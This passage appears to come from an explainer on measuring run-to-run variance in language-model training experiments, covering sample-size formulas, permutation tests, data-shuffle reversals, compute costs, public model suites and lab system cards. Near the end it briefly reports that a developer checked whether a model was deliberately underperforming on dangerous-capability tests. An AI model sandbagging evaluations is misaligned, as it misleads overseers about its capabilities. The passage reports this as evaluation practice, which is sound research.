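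The formula requires a value for $\sigma$, which a small pilot can estimate only roughly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from their three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. They aimed for 90% power, which raises the formula's multiplier from 15.7 to about 21, and calculated that they needed 11 runs per side to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points. They would need 3 runs per side if the true standard deviation were at the low end of the interval, and about 400 if it were at the high end.

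The formula also assumes that results scatter around one average. When each run either succeeds or fails, the researcher should compare failure rates instead, which takes many more runs. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 25% takes about 55 runs in each group.

For small experiments, a permutation test is safer because it doesn't assume a bell curve. It measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. With three runs per order, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 0.1 even if every safety-last run scores higher than every safety-first run. With four per order, the minimum is about 0.03.

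### How often one shuffle gives the wrong answer

Sweeney tested the reliability of comparing two training mixtures using only one run of each. He fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, one split 50/50 and the other 70/30, with 25 shuffles of each. Then he counted how often comparing single shuffles gave the opposite result from comparing the averages.

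| Learning rate | Gap divided by shuffle noise | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 1.43 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.49 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | 0.30 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a single comparison was little better than a coin toss. The observed reversal rates closely match the rates expected if the noise follows a bell curve, which are about 16%, 36% and 42% for these three ratios. By the sample-size formula, gaps of these sizes would need about 8, 65 and 175 shuffles per side.

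Even 25 shuffles were therefore too few to tell which mixture was better at the two higher learning rates, where the average gaps were less than two standard errors from zero. A different mixture came out ahead at the highest learning rate, but that may be chance. All the gaps were tiny differences in loss, so the experiment shows that shuffling can make a close comparison misleading, not that it usually changes a model's behaviour much.

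### What the runs cost

Madaan and colleagues trained each of their 7-billion-parameter models on 256 A100 chips for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,000 GPU-hours per run. A comparison with 16 runs per side would take nearly half a million GPU-hours. Their ten runs shared one data order, so the spread between them does not include the effect of shuffling the data.

*Signal and Noise* suggests estimating seed noise from the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than training again with new seeds. This may be adequate for an average test score, but it is risky for dispositions. Neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training, so they would probably fail on much the same jailbreaks, while a new pretraining run could fail on different ones.

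Using public collections of models is a better way to save money. The MultiBERTs and the PolyPythias both contain models pretrained with many different seeds. *DataDecide* (2025) includes more than 30,000 checkpoints from models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues studied 75 pretraining runs from *DataDecide* and released their post-trained models with the judge's labels for every prompt.

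All of these collections used shuffled data. They are enough to measure run-to-run variation and to test the order of post-training stages on several base models. To test a chosen pretraining order, a researcher would have to branch from the public checkpoints and train further.

### What laboratories report

Developers of the largest models could measure run-to-run variation most directly, but there seem to be no public figures for how much such a model's refusals would change if its developer trained it again. A system card, the report a laboratory publishes with a new model, typically describes that model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also describes tests on several snapshots from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without harmlessness training.

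thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, quotes another such comparison. To check whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one.

These comparisons can show how a disposition develops during training. But they don't include a second run with a new seed, so they can't show whether a refusal rate is typical of the training recipe or specific to the one model it produced. Repeating only the post-training would be a first step, though it would miss variation from pretraining. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, it cost about 4% as much as another pretraining run.
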